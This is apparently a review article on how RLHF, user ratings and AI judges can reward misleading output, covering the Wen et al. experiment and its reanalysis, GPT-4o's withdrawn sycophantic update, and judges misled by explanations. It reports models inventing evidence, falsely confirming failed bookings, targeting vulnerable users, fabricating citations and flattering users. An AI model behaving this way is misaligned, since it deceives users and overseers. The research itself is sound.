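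Researchers also draw different conclusions from PhyWorld, an experiment that trained video models on simple two-dimensional mechanics. Motamed and colleagues cite it as a sign that models can learn physical laws with enough data, while Jain and Wu stress that the models predicted familiar situations well but did not reliably do so for new ones.

Training on correct motion seems to help. Jain and Wu trained Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated clips, and its trajectory error fell by about 20% while SSIM hardly changed, so a developer watching only SSIM would have missed the improvement. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because they used the same 100 clips to pick the best saved version of the model and to measure the improvement. Thozhiyoor and colleagues report that a small add-on trained on 100 examples brought the acceleration of falling objects closer to Earth's gravity and corrected the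 unequal rates.

Tuning to a physics score is riskier. Rädsch and colleagues note that developers now aim for high scores on Physics-IQ, which had its own competition in 2025. The PhaseLock method uses a video generated in two steps to guide the usual 50-step generation. Li and Wang found that it raised CogVideoX's Physics-IQ score from 0.301 to 0.351 but lowered the model's score on their corrected version from 0.737 to 0.707. They recommend that developers publish the corrected score with a measure of how much a model's videos of the same scene vary.

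## An experiment on training with human feedback, and its reanalysis

People can check a generated video by measuring how fast a ball falls in it. Checking a complicated computer program or an argument about a long text takes much longer, so developers of AI assistants often train on people's approval instead. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward model that predicts people's ratings.

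Researchers often cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues to show that training with human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. The team presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A reanalysis has since found serious flaws in it. The dispute is mostly about what information the models were given and what information the reward was based on.

### Two tasks with known answers

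Wen and colleagues needed tasks on which people make mistakes but for which the right answers were already known. For reading, they used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

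The programming tasks came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate sample answers, then applied RLHF and compared the versions before and after. They used three different rewards:

- In one reading run, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments.
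- In another reading run, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models.
- In programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and relied heavily on the results. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

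After training, 35 people hired online judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could only search for the relevant part. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

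### More approval without more correct answers

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, but correctness hardly changed. In the reading run with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reproduces the result. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF.

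Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the rise in the false positive rate. They calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes after RLHF. Nor can a lack of effort, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540.

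As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with rewards based on the true answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the outputs misleading.

### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained version produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with precise figures for the savings to Britain and Australia. One evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

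Some of the evidence was real but selective. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. The versions from before and after RLHF both wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. An evaluator noticed that the earlier version's quotation didn't support its answer, but thought the trained version had provided "the evidence needed". The trained version also contradicted itself less. The earlier version's arguments might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

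The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained version passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. Yet it passed all of the evaluator's tests, while the earlier version failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branches, so evaluators had to depend on their tests. It also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes they usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

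Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detection method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll admired the experiment and wanted to build on it. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward. They got the same result, with the reward rising and correctness falling slightly. But they also found that the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the published version of the model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

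A model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time on a two-option test, whatever the questions are. The repetition becomes obvious only when somebody lists the answers side by side, so nobody reading a single answer with its argument could have noticed it.

Chandna and colleagues then found the likely cause in the code. It cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, although the model could have handled about 4,000. They had GPT-4o, a larger language model, check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the questions.

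The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model's training data didn't include the stories either. Without access to the story, a reward model can't distinguish an invented quotation from a real one, so it can only learn which arguments tend to sound right.

Wen and colleagues described their training as "standard, innocuous practices", and readers had little chance of discovering the problem. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it. Readers therefore couldn't rely on the table to tell which models received the story.

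### The same training with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts to have the model reason before it answered and to show the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story.

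With the evidence available to both, training on a reward learned from human preferences made the model much better at the task. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and hid the stories from the reward model again. Correctness stayed close to chance, so the full stories were essential to the improvement. But correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. This test doesn't support the claim in their summary that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern. The pattern disappeared even when the information was missing, so the older model or the original prompts must have contributed to it.

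They define the problem as cases in which the reward rises and correctness falls. This definition leaves out a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at chance, even though such a model can still mislead people.

The reanalysis has other limits. It reran only one of the three settings, and it included no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the retrained model's wrong answers are harder to spot. Each run took about three days on eight expensive processors, which is partly why there were so few runs.

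Even if those wrong answers became harder to spot, the overall effect could still be good. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, while correctness rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training (46.7% of 51) and about 20 afterwards (70.2% of 28). A user would accept fewer wrong answers, although each would be more convincing.

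The programming result is less in doubt, although nobody has rerun it. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could encourage dense, unreadable programs, and unreadability was one of the traits that misled the students. But the reward came from running the programs, so it at least depended on whether they worked. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

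### Whether limited information is realistic

Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and his co-authors consider the flaws in the reward models part of the design rather than bugs, because human raters also work with limited information. A rater with a few minutes can't check a long article. Wen and his co-authors add that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

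This is a fair description of many raters, but it is less convincing as a defence of this experiment, because the people who judged the final answers could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward models were not given the passage. Wen also pointed out that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

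The shortened stories are harder to defend than the weak reward. Users do ask AI systems questions that the systems lack the information to answer, and a good response is to say so, but in this experiment the model had to choose an option and argue for it. It couldn't get better at reading a story it had not received, so training could improve little except the argument.

The general point doesn't depend on the experiment, so the criticism doesn't refute it. A judge who lacks the evidence to tell a right answer from a wrong one will give both the same score if their arguments are equally good. Training on that score can't favour the right answer, and the only way to raise the score is to improve the arguments. Chandna and colleagues agree that this incentive exists, and say it has already caused trouble in products trained on users' ratings.

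The size of the effect is still unsettled for ordinary training, where reward models usually see some of the evidence and the model can often find the right answer. The reading experiment is not a sound basis for estimating it, because the 24-point rise in the false positive rate came from a setup in which real improvement was nearly impossible.

### Earlier evidence on flattering answers

Researchers already suspected that raters reward agreeable answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake.

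The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote answers that either corrected the user or agreed convincingly. They scored the answers with the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", while the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the result may reflect a preference for detail as much as for flattery.

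In a second, fairer comparison, the correction also explained the mistake. The preference model usually scored this correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also generally preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

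Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a slight bias in the preference data carries over into a trained model's behaviour.

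One kind of sycophancy was repeating a user's error, such as attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. This became rarer when the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score from the preference model, but more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. A preference model's effect on truthfulness can therefore depend on how developers use it.

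### A shopping assistant that had the facts

Some newer experiments avoid the main flaw in the reading task by giving the model the information it needs. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot had a table of each product's features, with some entries marked as unspecified. The customer could not see the table and had to ask. For instance, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

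A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings for training. In ordinary RLHF, it rated the conversation straight away. In the alternative, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, it learned whether the product met its needs before rating the conversation. They measured the real benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price.

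With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell, eventually below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. Both improved when the ratings were given with hindsight.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning how their purchase had turned out.

| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
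|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both chatbots at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but weaker evidence about how much RLHF changed the chatbot, because the experiment didn't include a version without RLHF.

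In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at what the chatbots trained on immediate ratings told customers. The table shows how often one of them, based on Llama 3 8B, said a product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
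| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The chatbot became more accurate about products that had the feature, because it said almost every product had it. Averaged over the three situations, the share of correct statements fell from about 71% to 44%. The researchers also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These estimates changed much less than its statements did, which suggests that the model still represented the facts but reported them less often.

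The second paper used chatbots trained for the first, so the two are not independent. The models are small, other language models supplied the ratings, and customers could not check a claim before rating it. But the experiment does show that giving the model the facts isn't enough, because the rater needs them too.

### Citations that nobody checks

Invented references are a natural test for newer models because a false citation looks as plausible as a real one until somebody looks it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked 12 versions of openly available models 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. Others had also gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and produce preferred answers.

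The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking explicitly for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The model scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

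This shows that a careless judge would approve of the change, but not that such a judge caused it. Naboulsi acknowledges another explanation, which is that a model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply citations when asked, and some will be false. He had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. To settle the question, someone would have to vary the reward during training and see whether fabrication varied with it.

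### Preferences that do improve correctness

Human preferences can be a partial guide to correctness, especially when people can see the evidence. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations with the relevant source material in view. They rated the two conversations equally good in 39 pairs. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%, and the AI judge may have made mistakes.

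Ordinary users' votes are harder to interpret. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. Experts checked 100 comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. The votes are therefore informative, but the researchers treat them as personal preferences, not judgments of correctness.

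Results also depend on what a reward model has learned to reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that RLHF with a leading reward model greatly improved scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which an AI judge picks the better answer. The same training lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows specific instructions, such as a word limit. When the researchers instead rewarded answers for meeting a checklist of requirements, scores rose modestly on every benchmark. But the ordinary reward model produced much higher scores on AlpacaEval, so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen it.

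*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports a similar contrast. RLHF on human preferences sometimes made summaries less factual, particularly those written by a LLaMA model. Training instead on preferences derived from automatic checks of factual consistency improved factuality for every model tested, without reducing overall quality. However, the researchers used automatic metrics for both training and final scoring, so some of the gain may reflect errors that the metrics share.

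Feedback after the outcome may also help beyond the task used in training. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots only on selling products, then gave them a general test of hallucination, the tendency to state false information. The original model's average score was 0.44, where higher is better. Training on immediate ratings left the score almost unchanged at 0.43, while training with hindsight raised it to 0.50.

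## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained and tested an update to ChatGPT partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account. The company trains its models first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning with several rewards, which reflect, for instance, whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes involving fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations.

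OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman* (Del Valle) reports that Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged the problem less than 48 hours after announcing the update. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

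### Agreement that users should not have received

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the assistant should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said.

OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. The person was deliberately testing the model, so the example doesn't show how often such failures occurred, and OpenAI published no figure for that.

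### What the checks found before release

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions to test mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health.

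OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users and comparing it with the existing one. These users seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model on such ratings, so a good result partly reflected the success of that training. The hydrologists who kept tuning until their models fitted the held-out data had the same problem.

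A later Stanford study with 2,405 participants, described in Lee (2026), *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, suggests why people might like such a model. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. If the trial users reacted similarly, their approval would have counted in favour of the behaviour that OpenAI later had to remove.

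The remaining check was informal. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model to see whether it behaves as it should, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said this model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results. It launched the model because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

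Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, considers this the biggest mistake. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more forgiving, because models that feel odd are common, it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure.

The testers were right about the model despite the users' misleading approval, but one case doesn't show that impressions are generally better. People remember this warning because it came true, and OpenAI hasn't said how often testers have doubts about a model that turns out fine. The testers had an easier job than the pathologists who judged virtual stains, because anyone looking for excessive praise can see it in the text. They also judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, while users who rate an answer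 with a thumbs-up mostly judge whether they liked it.

### How a useful signal could make the model worse

OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the new feedback signal probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The feedback signal still had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

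The company had tested each change separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives an honest answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of two changes gives the flattering answer 2 extra points. The honest answer still scores 1 point higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher and training pushes the model towards flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem unless the tests also measured how much the honest answer's lead had shrunk.

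Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He also cites John Schulman, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as users do with thumbs-up buttons.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. The company could retrain the update with and without the thumbs signal and compare the results. It has not published such a comparison, the weights it gave to the different rewards, or the results of the trial. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". The account is much weaker evidence of the cause than of what the company did and decided, which is credible because OpenAI was admitting an embarrassing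 mistake.

Data from other sources only partly support this explanation. In three collections of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often largest when the user was right. But among Chatbot Arena users' votes, the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In a collection with annotators from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. None of these collections contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but Chatbot Arena's votes are probably the most similar.

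Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

The thumbs signal was a known risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots only on approval from users simulated by language models. Their main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

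In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another model scored how satisfied each user would be. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, trained the chatbot to produce more like the first group and fewer like the second, and used the new version in the next round. They used 128,000 starting prompts in 28 variants of four settings.

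| Setting | Starting prompts | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | 76,800 | Encourage harmful wishes, such as taking drugs |
| Help with bookings | 12,800 | Say that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky actions | 25,600 | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

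Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, so they rated a false confirmation higher than a truthful report of the failure.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy setting. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Spot checks could easily miss this, because someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users.

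Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change too. Even chatbots trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behaviour often scored no worse than before. When such users made up only 2% of the total, there was no difference in scores.

One attempted remedy was to add ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Another remedy, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to notice.

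These experiments show that approval alone can teach a chatbot to manipulate people, but not that this happened at OpenAI, which combined approval with other rewards. No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulated ones to reward bad behaviour. GPT-4o's flattery was also widespread enough for the public to notice within days, unlike behaviour aimed at one user in fifty.

### What OpenAI changed

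OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and describe known limitations when announcing updates.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released that August. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal to reduce it. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, the standard model gave free users sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75% less often.

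The results from real conversations are more convincing. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the scores used in training and in the final test. If one grader produced both, the model's test score could have risen partly because the model learned what that grader misses.

### Sycophancy in later models

Outside researchers found in 2026 that the problem persists, particularly when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user argued for up to 25 turns and adapted each message to the last reply. The table shows how often each tested model ended up asserting the falsehood, over 100 questions.

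| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Depending on the model, 2% to 8% of the cases were questions it had not answered correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts on these questions. Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

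Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position even though the reply abandoned it, so many of these failures were not due to ignorance. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left it out.

Results also depend on the user's phrasing. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat. Newer models tended to resist an obvious request for confirmation. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" but 14 points more often when the sentence ended in "maybe?" Writing "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. These choices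 have no correct answer, so the study measures agreement, not error. Parikh warns that a test with fixed wording could make a model look cured if its developers had trained it on similar requests.

Measurements on real conversations are rarer. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, used an automatic classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Outside researchers usually send their questions through a developer interface instead of the app, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that this can change the result.

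OpenAI still has to decide what to do when its checks give conflicting results. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on the models it introduced in ChatGPT that August, has no section on sycophancy but covers related risks. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, a statistically significant decline from 96.7% for the previous model. A trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model while it investigated the discrepancy. OpenAI had also relied on a user trial when its checks conflicted in April 2025, but this time the trial measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction.

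## Judges shown wrong answers with plausible explanations

Trials with real users are slow, and users often can't tell whether an answer is right, so developers increasingly have one AI model judge the output of another. In training, the judge's verdicts can replace human ratings as the reward. In evaluation, a judge can grade answers whose wording varies too much for a simple program to match them against an answer key. Some models also check their own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a change to a program and then reviews it.

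An AI judge often receives an explanation along with the answer. A bad explanation can expose a wrong answer, but a model that has reached a wrong answer can usually write a plausible explanation for it, and the judge may rely on that explanation instead of checking the answer.

### One answer, judged with and without an explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with JUPE, a benchmark of questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. In the main set, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 84 questions correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen AI judges then received each picture, question and answer, but no answer key. They rated each answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the researchers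 counted the first two ratings as rejections.

The judges also rated the same answers with three versions of an explanation attached. The first, plain version was a short justification by GPT-5.4 mini. For example, it justified the answer "Ethiopia" to a question about the second-lowest line on a chart by stating that Ethiopia's line ends just above Pakistan's. The second version was the reasoning the model had written while answering. For the third, the model rewrote that reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, including compliments, threats and appeals to experts.

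| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges already accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation. A plain explanation raised this false positive rate to 70.3%. Persuasion techniques did not raise it further on average, and the most rhetorical explanations were no more effective than the others. After seeing a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had earlier called definitely incorrect.

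But the judges' overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain explanation, the average judge caught about 29 of the 96 wrong answers instead of 41, but accepted about 73 of the 84 right answers instead of 64, which offset most of the loss. GPT-5.4 mini was right 47% of the time, but a developer who used these judges to estimate that figure would have got about 67% without explanations and 78% with them.

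### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can show whether a judge has become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to say yes. Suppose a number represents how right each answer seems to the judge. Right answers get higher numbers on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge accepts every answer above some threshold.

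Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

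d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

The function z turns a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. The curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Without an explanation, judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones, which gives a discriminability (d′) of about 0.54 and a threshold (c) of about −0.46. With a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7% of the wrong answers and 12.6% of the right ones, so d′ is about 0.61 and c about −0.84. Judges who saw the explanation were much more willing to accept answers, but barely better at telling right from wrong. If only c had changed, they would have rejected 28% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, which is close to what they did.

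Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge. With plain explanations, c fell by 0.39 on average, and d′ rose by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no change. The explanations made the judges more lenient without making them clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were already bad at this, since a judge with a d′ of 0.54 would be correct only about 61% of the time given equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even with the best possible threshold.

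### Empty and mismatched explanations

The judges might have been reacting to any extra text, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, every answer came with the same paragraph about "key visual elements" and "contextual clues", which contained no information about the question. The judges became slightly stricter, rejecting 45.5% of the wrong answers. In the second, each answer came with reasoning about a different question of the same type. The judges then rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers, but also 54.0% of the right ones. Apparently, text that supported the particular answer being judged made them lenient.

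The judges did use the pictures. When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank ones for 11 of the judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. But visual aids can also mislead judges. In a separate test with photographs of everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain explanation. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, the judges rejected 50.3%, although the box showed only where the object was.

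Persuasive explanations misled the judges even on questions they could answer correctly. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, and without explanations they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. With persuasive explanations, they rejected 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly, but explanations still raised the share of wrong answers it accepted by about 6 percentage points.

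### Two judges that resisted

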